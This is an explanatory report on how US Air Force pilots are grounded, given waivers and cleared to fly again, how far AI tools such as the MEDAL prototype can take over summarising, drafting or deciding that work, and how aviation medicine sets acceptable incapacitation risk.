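# Using AI to clear military pilots to fly again after illness or injury: testing, errors and human review

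## How a military pilot is grounded and cleared to fly again

Military pilots must meet medical standards that are typically stricter than those for staying in the armed forces. A pilot who falls ill or gets hurt must stop flying until a medical authority clears her to fly again, with or without restrictions. A doctor at her base may make that decision in a single appointment, or it may take months and pass through several offices, where most of the people involved know her only from a written file.

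In 2025 a team at the US Defense Health Agency, which runs the American military's hospitals and clinics, showed a prototype AI system that takes under 30 seconds to draft the paperwork for the longer route. Language models, which are trained on text, suit this work because they can read and write documents such as medical records and waiver drafts. How much of the job they could take over depends on who does each part of it today. The central figure is the flight surgeon, a military physician trained in aviation medicine who examines aircrew and recommends or decides whether they may fly.

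People often use "clearance" for three different decisions. After a minor illness, a clinician at the base can return a pilot to flying without special permission. A waiver is formal permission to fly despite a disqualifying condition, which is a diagnosis, injury or treatment that would otherwise bar the pilot from flying. An office above the base normally grants it. An appeal is a request for the authorities to reconsider a waiver decision that went against the pilot. The US Air Force has published fairly detailed rules for all three, and the career of one imaginary pilot can show how they fit together.

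### Grounding, and the return after a minor illness

Suppose a captain who flies fighters comes down with a chest infection. Any clinician in the military medical system may ground her, with or without training in aviation medicine. The clinician fills in a form that moves her from "up" to "down" status and notifies the base's flight medicine clinic. Under the governing rulebook, the Department of the Air Force's *Medical Examinations and Standards* (2020), or DAFMAN 48-123, if there is enough concern about a pilot's ability to fly safely, she should stay grounded until clinicians have enough data to feel confident, however long that takes. The form goes to her squadron and must not include her diagnosis, but it may list other work she can still do, such as simulator training.

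Clearing a pilot to fly again is harder than grounding one. The U.S. Air Force's *Flight and Operational Medicine Program (FOMP)* (2020), the companion manual on how flight medicine clinics run, allows only clinicians with credentials and privileges in flight medicine to return aircrew to flying. These include flight surgeons, as well as physician assistants and nurse practitioners who have completed the aviation medicine courses. The rules treat acute illnesses and injuries as temporary restrictions that typically need no waiver, so once the captain's infection has resolved, the clinician only needs to record the decision and change her status on the form before she can fly.

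Even for a simple decision about whether a pilot can fly, flight medicine staff must first review any care she received elsewhere, such as from a civilian doctor, a dentist or a mental health clinic. The pilot must tell them about that care. The Department of the Air Force allows clinicians to decide remotely for Guard and Reserve crews who work far from a flight medicine clinic. The clinician must first speak to both the treating provider and the pilot, and must be confident that the symptoms and the side effects of treatment have sufficiently resolved.

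### From diagnosis to waiver request

A year later, a heart scan shows that the captain's aorta, the body's main artery, measures 4.3 centimetres across where it leaves the heart. She feels well, but her flight surgeon grounds her again and checks the finding against the Medical Standards Directory, the Air Force's list of disqualifying conditions. The list includes diseases and disorders of the aorta, so she cannot fly again without a waiver.

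The flight surgeon should submit the waiver request only when the specialists have settled on a course of treatment and the patient is stable on it. If she had needed surgery to repair an aneurysm, a dangerous widening of the artery, she would have had to wait at least six months after the operation to be considered for a waiver. Because she has aortic disease, the personnel authorities must separately decide whether she may stay in the Air Force at all. The flight surgeon has to start that review and report its result, or explain why the result is missing.

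The request itself rests on the aeromedical summary, the document in which the flight surgeon sets out history, findings, treatment and recommendation. For a case like the captain's, the U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace Medicine Waiver Guide* (2022) lists what belongs in it and what has to come with it:

- a full history with all pertinent physical findings, negative ones included, the diagnostic work and treatment so far, current medicines with doses, and her present level of activity;
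- the treating specialist's consultation report and all later notes;
- results of every other relevant test, with the imaging and procedure reports;
- an echocardiogram, and a CT scan with contrast or an MRI of the whole aorta, with the measured size corrected for body surface area.

If an item is missing, the flight surgeon must explain why in the summary. The flight surgeon must also have judged that the condition meets the general waiver criteria, including that it carries no risk of sudden incapacitation.

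The waiver guide has chapters on more than a hundred conditions, from acne to psychotic disorders. Each chapter typically tells the flight surgeon whether a waiver is possible, who grants it, whether specialists must review the case, and what to send. The opening page describes the guide as guidance for flight surgeons, not policy. It "does not replace individualized clinical judgment" or limit the decisions open to the physician, and it does not override newer medical evidence or later changes to the standards. A flight surgeon can therefore depart from the guide for a good clinical reason without breaking a rule, and may still misjudge a patient while following it exactly.

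The chapters also differ in age. In the September 2022 edition, the chapter on aortic aneurysm dates from August 2022, while the next one, on diseases of the aortic valve, dates from December 2015. Standards can change a lot in that time. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the Air Force changed its migraine policy after comparing data on aviators and non-aviators. Pilots once had to go a year without a migraine before they could fly again, but most can now return within three to six months.

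### Specialist advice

The base sends the captain's file to the chief of aerospace medicine at her major command, one of the large organisations, such as Air Combat Command, that make up the Air Force. The guide requires specialist review for aortic disease, so that office refers her to the Aeromedical Consultation Service (ACS), a unit of the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine in Ohio that advises on difficult waiver cases. The base cannot refer her there directly.

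The ACS may review the file alone or call the pilot in for a visit, for which her orders allow ten days plus travel. Her base must send the original cardiac images and electrical tracings so that the ACS cardiologists can read them themselves rather than rely on the flight surgeon's account. They send their recommendation to the command through the Air Force's electronic waiver tracking system within three working days of reaching it. After an in-person visit, the final report may take up to 60 working days.

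The ACS assesses the medical risk and makes a recommendation. The Department of the Air Force states explicitly that the ACS has no power to grant or refuse a waiver. The ACS's opinion still carries weight, because the physician who decides will seldom know as much about an unusual heart condition as the cardiologists who examined the pilot.

In 2021 the ACS carried out 2,255 waiver evaluations and recommended a return to flying in 90% of them. This high rate covers only pilots and other aircrew whose treatment had already stabilized and whose flight surgeons thought a waiver was worth requesting, so it excludes those who never applied. A recommendation to return may also restrict what the person flies. The rate doesn't measure how many of the recommendations were right.

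The waiver guide reports 48 cases in the tracking system for the group of diseases that includes the captain's: aortic aneurysm, peripheral vascular disease and arterial clots. Of these, 39 ended in a waiver, including 24 of the 29 in the flying class that covers trained pilots. Eight of the nine refusals involved an aortic valve that leaked or had two flaps instead of three. A pilot with a widened aorta and a normal valve therefore has reason for optimism, though 48 cases across several diseases are too few for a reliable forecast.

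### The decision, and what follows it

The office that grants or refuses a waiver is the waiver authority. Under the 2020 manual it varies with the person applying:

| Who needs the waiver | Waiver authority |
|---|---|
| Trained active-duty pilot | Chief of aerospace medicine at the major command |
| Applicant for pilot training | The Air Force's accession medical waiver division |
| Trained Reserve or Guard pilot | Chief of aerospace medicine of the Reserve or the Guard |
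| Applicant to test pilot school | Chief of aerospace medicine at Air Force Materiel Command |

A major command may delegate the power in writing to named physicians at a base, in keeping with their training. Those physicians cannot delegate it further. Headquarters may reserve decisions on certain conditions for itself. A pilot applies to her own command even when she is stationed on another command's base, so an Air Mobility Command pilot stationed on a training command's base applies to Air Mobility Command.

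The captain can receive an unrestricted waiver, a restricted one or a refusal. Restrictions depend on the physical demands of the aircraft. One category limits a pilot to low-G aircraft such as tankers, transports and bombers, and another to aircraft without ejection seats. A third is written for the individual, such as a requirement to fly only with another qualified pilot. According to the guide, a waiver for an aneurysm of the aorta in the chest would probably be limited to aircraft that are not high-performance, but restrictions may be unnecessary for a widening at the root found by chance, as hers was. The waiver authority decides between these two readings, and its choice determines whether she can remain a fighter pilot. If her waiver is restricted, the Air Force does not have to find her a flying position.

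After a waiver is approved, a pilot still needs a medical certificate before she can fly again. The U.S. Air Force classes her job as "flight safety critical", and for such jobs only a flight surgeon may issue the certificate after a waiver. A physician assistant or nurse practitioner may clear her after a chest infection, but not after a condition that required a waiver.

A waiver has an expiry date if the condition may progress or needs rechecking, and is indefinite if the condition should stay stable for the foreseeable future. Before the captain's waiver expires, her flight surgeon sends an updated summary with a new history and examination, any new symptoms, and all tests and specialist reports since the last request. If the condition worsens significantly, or her health changes in some other way, the waiver lapses automatically and she returns to "down" status until a new evaluation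 is complete and a new waiver is granted.

### Appeals, and the rules now in force

If the command refuses, the captain may appeal in writing to the same waiver authority. Under the 2020 manual, appeals "typically" rest on information the authority has not yet considered, and the authority "should" consult the next level up before denying one. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN 48-123 Guidance Update* (2025), a memorandum of 29 July that circulates in an unofficial copy, made both the new information and the consultation mandatory. It also made the medical standards office of Air Force Medical Command, a headquarters that is bringing the service's medical units together, the final medical authority on appeals.

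If the medical appeals fail, the only remaining option is an exception to policy. The Secretary of the Air Force may accept more risk than the Surgeon General advises, without disputing the doctors' judgment. The memorandum allows this only after the pilot has exhausted the medical appeals.

DAFMAN 48-123 has been amended since 2020, but its current state is uncertain. The memorandum was to lapse after one year, or sooner if a revision of the manual absorbed it, so it can no longer be in force on its own authority. No successor memorandum or rewritten manual is publicly known. The new appeal route was still in use in July 2026, when the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Fit to Fight* (2026) reported that the tracking system now sends appeals to Air Force Medical Command automatically.

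The 2020 manual gives the major commands the power to grant waivers for trained pilots. Medical staff have been moving from those commands to the new headquarters in stages, and the Air Force Medical Service's *AFMS Pulse* (2026) announced that about 1,500 of them, from eight bases, would move starting on 29 June 2026. Moving staff does not in itself transfer legal authority, but anyone who builds software to route waiver requests would need to confirm with the Air Force that the major commands still have it.

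### Too few flight surgeons

A pilot with a serious diagnosis cannot return to flying without going through a flight surgeon, and the Air Force is short of flight surgeons. Its manuals let understaffed clinics hire contractors and civilians. The 2020 rules gave physician assistants and nurse practitioners a larger role, although they may not work at a base where no flight surgeon is available to oversee them. If no flight surgeon is available to examine a pilot, another clinician may do it, and the major command reviews the result. These arrangements spread routine work among more people but do little to ease the shortage for waivers, because a flight surgeon must still be the senior reviewer of every flying waiver that leaves the base.

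Training more flight surgeons takes time. After the aviation medicine courses, a new flight surgeon works under supervision for at least six months. In that period, the U.S. Air Force asks for 35 decisions on whether aircrew may fly, five annual flight physicals and four waiver packages, though a supervisor may accept fewer from someone who shows the skill. A physician can therefore qualify after preparing four waiver requests, although the waiver guide covers more than a hundred conditions. Physicians with so little experience would most welcome software that drafts the summary, but they are also the least likely to notice what the draft has left out.

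### The Army and the Navy

The US Army and Navy also rely on flight surgeons, medical standards and waivers, but each reviews requests centrally, while the Air Force spreads the work over its major commands. Army requests go to an aeromedical activity at Fort Rucker, Alabama, and Navy requests go to the Naval Aerospace Medical Institute at Pensacola, Florida. Both services handle flight physicals and waivers in an electronic system separate from the Air Force's. The Navy can also convene a small local board of flight surgeons near the aviator's unit. The board can let him fly for a limited time during the central review, so he can return to flying sooner than the captain, on the judgment of physicians who can examine him in person.

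## What the software does: summarise, draft, recommend or decide

Software could send the captain's file to the right office, pull the heart findings out of ten years of medical records, write the aeromedical summary, propose a restricted waiver, or grant one. Sending the file to the wrong office delays the case by a few days, but wrongly granting a waiver can put an unfit pilot in a fighter, even though people call all of these tasks "automating" clearance. What a person still has to find out depends on what the software has already settled.

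| Task | What the software settles | What a human still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Routing a file | Which office receives it | Everything medical |
| Summarising a record | Which facts the physician sees first | That the facts are right and nothing important is missing |
| Drafting a waiver request | The order, wording and emphasis of the case | The same, and that the wording suits this patient |
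| Recommending an outcome | The answer the physician starts from | Whether the risk is acceptable for this pilot in this aircraft |
| Deciding the outcome | Whether the pilot flies | In advance, that the software is right often enough on cases like hers |

The scale applies to uses of software rather than to products. Physicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs can use two general chat tools to help document patient care, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. In a two-page memo, the department's inspector general questioned how well the department oversees the tools, but cited no specific case of danger to a patient. A physician can ask such a tool for a summary in one message and a recommendation in the next, and the recommendation needs much more checking.

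### Routing

Until spring 2026, Air Force waiver appeals went by email. They could sit in one of several inboxes, and few people could see their status. On 30 April the programme office replaced the emails with a module in the waiver tracking system, which routes appeals automatically and shows flight surgeons the status of each one. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center says that this cut processing times from weeks to days. The claim comes from the office that runs the system, which published no count of appeals and no averages, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Some gain is plausible, because an appeal could lose days in an unread inbox.

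As the center describes it, the module makes no medical assessment. If it sends a file to the wrong office, someone there will probably notice and forward it. Part of the delay in these cases evidently had nothing to do with medicine or writing, and the Air Force reduced that part without using AI, as far as its account shows.

### Summarising

The U.S. Military Entrance Processing Command (USMEPCOM) screens applicants to the armed forces. Before an applicant comes in for an examination, a clinician reads their medical history, a step the command calls a prescreen. In 2022 the command gained access to MHS GENESIS, the military's electronic health record, which gave its clinicians far more to read. Noack (2023) reported in *USMEPCOM Invests in AI to Aide Prescreen Process* that a single prescreen could take up to two hours. The command did nearly 498,000 prescreens in the 2025 fiscal year,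 55% more than two years earlier.

In May 2025, the US Military Entrance Processing Command (USMEPCOM) launched an AI tool that reads an applicant's medical documents and produces a short list of conditions for the clinician to consider. Clinicians did not have to use it, according to *USMEPCOM Launches AI Tool to Streamline Medical Reviews for Applicants* (Noack, 2025). Under the plan two years earlier, the software would also have sorted applicants by the complexity of their histories and highlighted disqualifying conditions. The command insisted that the software would make no decisions, but the analyst who coordinated the project described its job as "determining the significance of the applicant's medical history", which is a medical judgment. A list short enough to save time has to omit some information, and the software chooses what to omit before the clinician starts reading.

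A clinician can catch a false entry in such a list fairly easily by opening the document it came from, but she can find a missing entry only by reading the record, which the tool was meant to spare her. Suppose the captain fainted once, four years ago, and an emergency physician mentioned it in a note about dehydration. A summary that lists "dehydration, resolved" would be accurate but would omit the event a flight surgeon would most want to ask about.

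USMEPCOM's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) credits AI, among other changes, for a steep fall in waiting times. Prescreen approval took nine days on average at the start of fiscal year 2024 and under 24 hours by the end of fiscal year 2025. But in February 2025, three months before the AI tool arrived, the command had begun to authorise applicants automatically if their records showed 20 or fewer medical encounters, and to postpone the review until they were due to come in. An earlier redesign had let 82% of applicants at the pilot stations schedule an examination within 48 hours, according to *USMEPCOM Boosts Efficiency with New Prescreen Process*, a release from DVIDS, the military's news service. These figures don't show how much time the AI saved or how often its lists were complete.

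### Drafting, and what MEDAL showed

Military clinicians already use AI to draft clinical notes. The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) describes a tool that records an appointment, with the patient's consent, and writes the note. The agency offered it to about 400 clinicians at four hospitals and clinics in late 2025 and extended it to its facilities worldwide in 2026. The clinician must review and sign each note. The agency reports that the tool saves significant time but gives no figures.

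The clinician who signs such a note was in the room and can check it against her memory of the visit. A flight surgeon can't check much of a draft waiver request this way, because it rests on the work of cardiologists and radiologists she may never have met. The signed notes also become a permanent part of the patient's record, so software that drafts waivers from that record would read text that other software wrote, including any errors the clinician missed.

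The Defense Health Agency's prototype, MEDAL (Medical Evaluation for Defense Airmen's Readiness), drafts the waiver itself. Hammer (2025), in *From simulation to solution*, gives the agency's account. A team from its data and analytics office built MEDAL in August 2025 at a hackathon, a short contest to build working software, during a defence technology conference in Washington. The team combined readiness policies with synthetic patient records that resembled those in MHS GENESIS. The work took three to four days, with under 16 hours of coding. MEDAL came second against 50 other teams.

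The team reported only one result, the time saved. It said a waiver commonly takes a doctor anywhere from 30 minutes to several days, and that the prototype cut this to under 30 seconds. Hammer does not say whether the 30 seconds includes a physician's reading of the draft, though it seems too short for that. If a flight surgeon needs 20 minutes to check the draft against the record, a 30-minute job still takes 20 minutes. For waivers that take days, the saving depends on how she spends those days. Software can save most of the time she spends writing, but not the time she spends waiting for a hospital to send an MRI report.

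Drafting accounts for little of the total time in the captain's case. Her report from the ACS may take up to 60 working days after a visit. If her flight surgeon spent two full days on the summary, eliminating that work would shorten the two stages combined by about 3%. The saving would be a larger share of the total time for a pilot whose case needs no specialist review.

Hammer's article gives no accuracy figure, error count or number of test cases, and mentions no trial on a real patient's record. The judges were military technology leaders, and the article does not say that a flight surgeon compared the drafts with the surgeon's own work. This is normal for a week-long contest, which is meant to show that a team can build the software at all. But it means the 30-second figure measures only how fast the software produces a draft, not how good the draft is.

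The synthetic records may also have made the task easier, because real records are long, repetitive and sometimes contradictory. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* gives some idea of how much this can matter. It tested nine models on 80 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve, for whom a hospital's heart team had chosen between open surgery and a new valve delivered by catheter. It measured agreement with the team by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The models scored between −0.47 and 0.22 when given the original medical reports, and between −0.02 and 0.63 when given case summaries written by people, with guideline knowledge added to the prompt.

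Those models are well behind the best ones of 2026, and the researchers changed the records and the prompt at the same time, so the scores are not a reliable forecast for a current system. The gap is still a good reason to distrust MEDAL's test if its records were tidy.

Since the hackathon, the team has kept refining the application and has explored similar tools for other work. There is no known public news of MEDAL after December 2025. The Air Force's medical service presented its plans for data and AI at a conference in March 2026, but the session description, AMSUS's *Air Force Medical Service* (2026), does not mention a waiver tool. These systems are all American, and other countries' air forces may have similar tools.

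### Drafting a waiver or determining fitness

Reports about MEDAL differ on what it does. The agency writes of "aeromedical waiver generation", which means producing the document. iHLS's *The AI Tool That Turns Medical Clearance Into a 30-Second Task*, which relies on another outlet, says the software applies medical standards to determine whether a pilot meets the criteria for clearance. The Defense Post's *From Days to Seconds* says it automates clearance. The agency's account is first-hand and deserves more trust, but it is also imprecise. One team member spoke of the time doctors take to "process" waivers, and the team gave the software readiness policies as well as records, so the software may well have compared the patient with the rules in some way.

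A physician can check a draft by comparing it with the record, but to check a determination she has to work out the right answer herself or find cases where someone already knows it. A team could therefore show that MEDAL copies every test result accurately and still have no evidence that it can tell a fit pilot from an unfit one.

"Meets the criteria" also covers two different questions. A flight surgeon can confirm in a minute whether aortic disease is on the Air Force's list of disqualifying conditions, but deciding whether an aorta of 4.3 centimetres leaves the captain at risk of sudden incapacitation takes medical judgment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American civil pilots, separates the two questions in its new look-up tool, MedGuide. According to AVweb's *New FAA Tool Helps Pilots Check Medication Restrictions*, pilots can use it to find out whether a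 medicine is acceptable and how long to wait after starting it before flying, in most cases 48 hours. The FAA warns that the illness behind the prescription may still ground a pilot whose medicine is acceptable, and that nobody should base a medical decision on the tool alone.

### Recommending and deciding

Recommending an outcome means estimating what may happen to the pilot and judging whether that is tolerable. The ACS already does this without AI, using a risk matrix described in *USAFSAM Aeromedical Consultation Service Medical Risk Assessment and Airworthiness Matrix* (Mayes, Keirns and colleagues, 2023). If software made the recommendation, a physician would still have to decide whether she agreed, so she would need to see the reasons for it.

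Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, offers a large civilian example of software near this point on the scale. Since January 2026, it has required advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states under a trial scheme called WISeR. Private companies review the requests and may use AI. Medicare says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). But *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the agency soon wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The companies' pay depends partly on requests that do not end in payment, an incentive that military reviewers do not share.

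Medicare requires a clinician to review refusals because a wrong refusal can deprive a patient of treatment. The same rule for pilots would guard against wrongly keeping them grounded, but not against wrongly clearing them to fly. A pilot with a hidden heart problem could return to the cockpit without a physician having read her file.

Software can make decisions without being intelligent. The entrance command's rule about 20 encounters uses a simple count to settle whether an applicant may proceed. Since May 2026 another fixed rule has stopped the processing of applicants with any of 28 conditions, including narcolepsy, unless the waiver authority of the service they want to join makes an exception, according to DVIDS's *New Policy to Increase Efficiency in Military Accessions*. Both rules leave room for correction, because an applicant who passes the count still faces a review and an examination,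 and one stopped by the list can ask his recruiter to take up his case. A pilot with a waiver, by contrast, may be flying within days. If software granted waivers, people would first have to show that it was safe for every kind of case it would handle.

### The case for speed

While a fit pilot waits for a decision, her squadron can't schedule her to fly or train, and she lives with the uncertainty. The MEDAL team chose waivers because slow processing was known to limit how many pilots could fly. Anyone who objects to automation should consider the harm from these delays as well as the risk of error.

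Software that summarises and drafts could also save physicians time. Heidt's *The Waiver Process and Aircrew Member Access to AERO* describes a routine annual physical, in which an Army flight surgeon reviews the aviator's past records and conditions, goes through his hearing, vision, heart and laboratory results, and examines him. She writes an aeromedical summary only if she finds a disqualifying problem. Much of that summary repeats the record, and copying it out is a poor use of her time when flight surgeons are in short supply. A Defense Health Agency physician calls administrative work one of the primary causes of burnout among clinicians. Software might also be good at checking a file against the waiver guide's list of required tests before the file leaves the base. Cloys reports in *From weeks to minutes* that engineers elsewhere in the Air Force already use AI for first drafts of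 flight-test plans and hazard analyses.

Slow human review isn't necessarily safe. An FAA medical officer alleged that understaffing had delayed the agency's checks on medical certificates that examiners had already issued. Examiners issued 445,613 of them in 2023 alone. The FAA concluded that the allegations were unsubstantiated, but the federal office that handles whistleblower cases disagreed, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*. If the officer was right, some pilots were flying before the agency had finished reviewing their fitness.

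The FAA has since become much faster by ordinary means. AVweb's *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification* reports that the agency raised its number of medical officers from 52 to 78 and changed how it manages cases, and does not mention AI. The FAA has also proposed letting examiners certify some pilots with diabetes directly, which could spare about 3,000 applicants a year the extra review. Its backlog of deferred cases fell from nearly 13,000 at the start of 2025 to fewer than 4,000 by March 2026, according to NBAA (2026), the business aviation association. The Air Force cannot add flight surgeons so quickly, but it could still simplify its rules and fix its inboxes. Anyone making a fair case for AI has to show what the software would add to those changes.

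### A draft that contains the answer

The line between drafting and recommending is the easiest to cross without noticing. Software that drafts a complete aeromedical summary also recommends an outcome, even if its makers call it a drafting tool. If the draft of the captain's summary ends by proposing a waiver for low-G aircraft only, her flight surgeon may replace that proposal, but only after reading it, and reviewers tend to defer to a draft.

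A draft that leaves the recommendation blank can still influence the decision through the name it gives the captain's condition, because the waiver guide is stricter about an aneurysm than about a widening found by chance. Opening with "thoracic aortic aneurysm, 4.3 cm" makes her removal from fighters more likely than opening with "mild widening of the aortic root, found incidentally". The measurement is the same in both, so a physician who checks only the facts could approve either.

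One way to place such a draft on the scale is to remove its recommendation and give the rest to a second physician. If she could reasonably argue for either outcome, the software has only drafted. If the text supports only one outcome, either the facts allow only that one or the software's wording has ruled out the other. The flight surgeon can find out which by checking the record or talking to the captain, but the waiver authority typically has only the file. If the flight surgeon signs the draft without that check and the waiver authority relies on it, the software has in practice decided the case, even though two physicians signed it.

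## How much medical risk is acceptable in a pilot

The captain's aorta could tear in flight, and no scan can rule that out. Nor can a scan rule it out for a pilot with a normal heart, though a tear is much less likely. The physician or program deciding her case needs to know how much risk the Air Force will accept, of which event, and in which aircraft. The service's general waiver criteria describe acceptable risk only in words, and aviation physicians have spent about fifty years trying to express it in numbers.

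### The criteria in words

Before requesting a waiver, the flight surgeon must check the condition against a list of criteria in the 2020 manual. The condition must carry no risk of sudden incapacitation and only minimal potential for a subtle drop in performance, "particularly with regard to the higher senses". It must have resolved or be stable, and the flight surgeon must expect it to stay that way under the stresses of flying. If it could progress or come back, the first signs must be easy to detect and not endanger the pilot or anyone else. The Department of the Air Force also rules out conditions whose monitoring requires exotic tests, regular invasive procedures or frequent absences, and any that a pilot could not manage during sustained flying operations.

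The Army's list, which Heidt sets out, is similar but adds that continued flying must not aggravate the condition. It also requires that medicines not cause significant side effects in flight or mask the symptoms of something that could incapacitate the pilot. The Army's wording on subtle incapacitation is stricter, because it forbids "any potential risk" where the Air Force allows a minimal one. Subtle incapacitation is a concern for both services because a pilot whose reactions have slowed after a head injury, for example, may feel well and not realize that she should stop flying.

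Taken literally, "no risk of sudden incapacitation" would ground everyone, since even a healthy 30-year-old has some chance of a seizure or a heart attack. Flight surgeons have to read it as "no more than an acceptable risk", but the wording doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Evans (2009), in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots*, quoted a former safety director at Britain's aviation regulator: "Flying does not have to be safe - just safe enough". Evans was then head of aviation medicine at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flying.

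### The 1% rule

In 1973 Ian Anderson, a British physician who became Canada's director of civil aviation medicine, proposed that doctors aim for roughly the risk that engineers already accepted in aircraft. *Assessing aeromedical risk* (Gray, Bron and colleagues, 2019) gives that risk as one fatal accident in 10 million flying hours. In the 1980s a British workshop on aviation cardiology turned the idea into a limit for individual pilots by working backwards from a target for airline accidents.

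| Assumption | Rate that follows |
|---|---|
| Airliners should have no more than 0.1 fatal accidents per million flying hours, from all causes | 1 fatal accident in 10 million hours |
| Crew failures should cause no more than 10% of those | 1 in 100 million hours |
| Medical incapacitation should account for no more than 10% of crew failures | 1 in 1 billion hours |
| Only 1 incapacitation in 1,000 ends in a fatal accident | 1 incapacitation in 1 million hours |
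| A year has about 10,000 hours | 1 incapacitation in 100 years, or 1% a year |

The result depends most on the fourth line. The workshop assumed that a typical flight lasts an hour, of which about six minutes, around take-off and landing, are critical. It also assumed that the second pilot would fail to take over safely once in 100 attempts during those minutes, and never at any other time. Because the critical minutes make up a tenth of the flight, the second pilot would fail in one of every 1,000 incapacitations.

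The last line covers every hour of the year, including when the pilot is asleep, because illness can strike at any time. A pilot at the limit who flies 500 hours a year therefore has about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of becoming incapacitated in flight. The workshop also rounded its figures, because a year has 8,760 hours and one incapacitation per million hours is therefore 0.88% a year.

The result is easy to remember and to compare with medical studies, which often report the share of patients who have a heart attack or stroke each year. ICAO endorsed it, and the ACS used it for years. Although the workshop focused on heart disease, physicians came to apply the result to any illness that could suddenly incapacitate a pilot.

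### Why one number does not fit every pilot

The captain flies a fighter, and if it has only one seat, nobody can take over from her, so the factor of 1,000 no longer applies. Keeping the airline target would then limit her risk to one incapacitation in a billion hours, or about 0.001% a year, and no medical test could show that anyone meets that limit. An air force with single-seat fighters must therefore accept more risk per flying hour than the workshop accepted for airlines. It may still choose a limit of 1% a year, but it cannot derive that limit from the 1% rule.

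The Royal Canadian Air Force sorts aircrew into four categories by how much medical risk is acceptable. Pilots of fighters and tactical helicopters are in the strictest category, transport pilots are in the next, and cabin crew are in the most lenient. Gray and colleagues give sample limits for the risk of a sudden, incapacitating heart attack. Under these limits, a pilot's risk should be below 0.5% a year, or up to 1% if she flies only with another qualified pilot. For cabin crew, 2% may be acceptable.

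For airliners, by contrast, several specialists think 1% is too strict. Flights have become longer, so take-off and landing are a smaller share of each one. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the "1% Rule" as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*, redid the calculation for the FAA with an average flight of two hours and a critical period of 3% of flight time instead of 10%. On those figures, a pilot with a 1% annual risk contributes about 0.35 fatal accidents per billion hours, roughly a third of what the original rule allowed.

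They found much less agreement on how often a second pilot fails to take over. The evidence is one simulator study from 1984, in which crews failed once in 400 incapacitations. The workshop's figure of 1 in 100 allowed for the fact that crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong. A later proposal was 1 in 200. With everything else in the updated calculation held fixed, the original target of one fatal accident per billion hours corresponds to these annual limits:

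- about 2.8%, if the second pilot fails once in 100 times;
- 5.7%, if she fails once in 200 times;
- 11.4%, if she fails once in 400 times.

The acceptable risk therefore varies fourfold depending on one disputed number from a forty-year-old experiment. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas left the choice to the FAA's medical leadership as a matter of "risk appetite", and suggested repeating the simulator study. Canada's civil regulator already allows a 2% risk, or 5% for a pilot who flies with a safety copilot.

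The rule also covers only total incapacitation, but many medical events leave a pilot able to fly, perhaps less well. Gray and colleagues describe a 43-year-old airline pilot with occasional atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that he felt as mild palpitations. His risk of another episode was probably 2% to 5% a year, so a strict reading of the 1% rule would ground him. But an episode would hardly affect his flying, and his risk of a stroke or other clot was below 1%, so they concluded that he could keep his airline certificate. They would be more cautious about a pilot of a high-G aircraft, who could black out if the same irregular heartbeat occurred during a hard turn.

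The risk of heart disease rises steadily with age, so a fixed limit will exclude more pilots in their fifties, who are also the most experienced. The workshop's members acknowledged the link with age, and several later writers have wanted the assessment to account for it. An FAA project described in *Determining the acceptable pilot incapacitation rate for FAA class 1 medical certificates*, an entry in the Transportation Research Board's project list, includes a comparison of accident rates by age group and possible adjustments to the limit.

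### The Air Force's risk matrix

In 2017 and 2018 the US Air Force wanted more people to qualify for pilot training, and it looked more closely at applicants whom physicians had disqualified. The ACS needed to explain its recommendations to commanders, and the 1% rule did not cover events short of incapacitation. In early 2020 the ACS began work on the ACS Medical Risk Assessment and Airworthiness Matrix, or AMRAAM, named after an air-to-air missile.

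Mayes and colleagues adapted the matrix from a bulletin that Air Force engineers use to judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The matrix has five columns for the likelihood of a medical event (improbable, remote, occasional, probable and frequent) and four rows for its severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Each of the 20 cells has a score that places it in one of four levels of risk: low, medium, serious or high. The 1% rule corresponds to just one cell.

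The engineers' columns count failures per flying hour, while medical studies usually count events per patient per year, so the ACS had to convert them. An "occasional" event happens once in 10,000 to 100,000 hours. At the rarer end, the chance of getting through any one hour without it is 1 − 1/100,000. Multiplying that chance by itself for every hour of the year gives the chance of getting through the whole year, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one event:

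1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^(365.25 × 24) = 0.0839, or 8.39%

The same calculation for the more frequent end gives:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(365.25 × 24) = 0.5838, or 58.38%

Multiplying the 8,766 hours in a year by an hourly risk of 1 in 10,000 gives an average of 88 events per 100 pilots. The share of pilots who had an event would be lower than 88%, because some would have two or three.

The ACS rounded the range to 10–60%, which accepts slightly more risk than the engineers do. A condition with a 9% annual risk is "occasional" by the engineers' figures but falls one column lower in the AMRAAM. Labels also differ between countries. The Canadian air force calls any event above 2% a year "likely", which would include an 8% risk that the AMRAAM rates below "occasional". Software trained on one service's files would misread the other's, and Mayes and colleagues warn against using the matrix unadjusted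 outside the US Air Force.

The conversion from annual to hourly risk treats every hour of the year as equally risky. That is reasonable for an illness that occurs at random times. But if high G can trigger a condition, the condition is more likely to occur in a fighter than at rest, and an annual figure from hospital patients will understate the risk in flight.

### Lowering the risk

To use the matrix, the reviewers list every medical event that worries them in a case and choose a column and a row for each. The highest score sets the level for the whole case. If that level is low or medium, the pilot needs no restriction. If it is serious or high, the reviewers look for ways to lower it and then score the case again. The second score informs their recommendation.

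Treatment mainly makes an event less likely, while a change of aircraft or duties can make it less harmful. Mayes and colleagues give the example of a pilot with poor depth perception. In a single-seat aircraft, the problem is constantly present and could be critical or catastrophic. Moving the pilot to remotely piloted aircraft doesn't improve depth perception, but it makes a mistake much less harmful. Restricting the captain to aircraft with a second pilot would likewise leave the risk from her aorta unchanged, but the other pilot could land if she were incapacitated.

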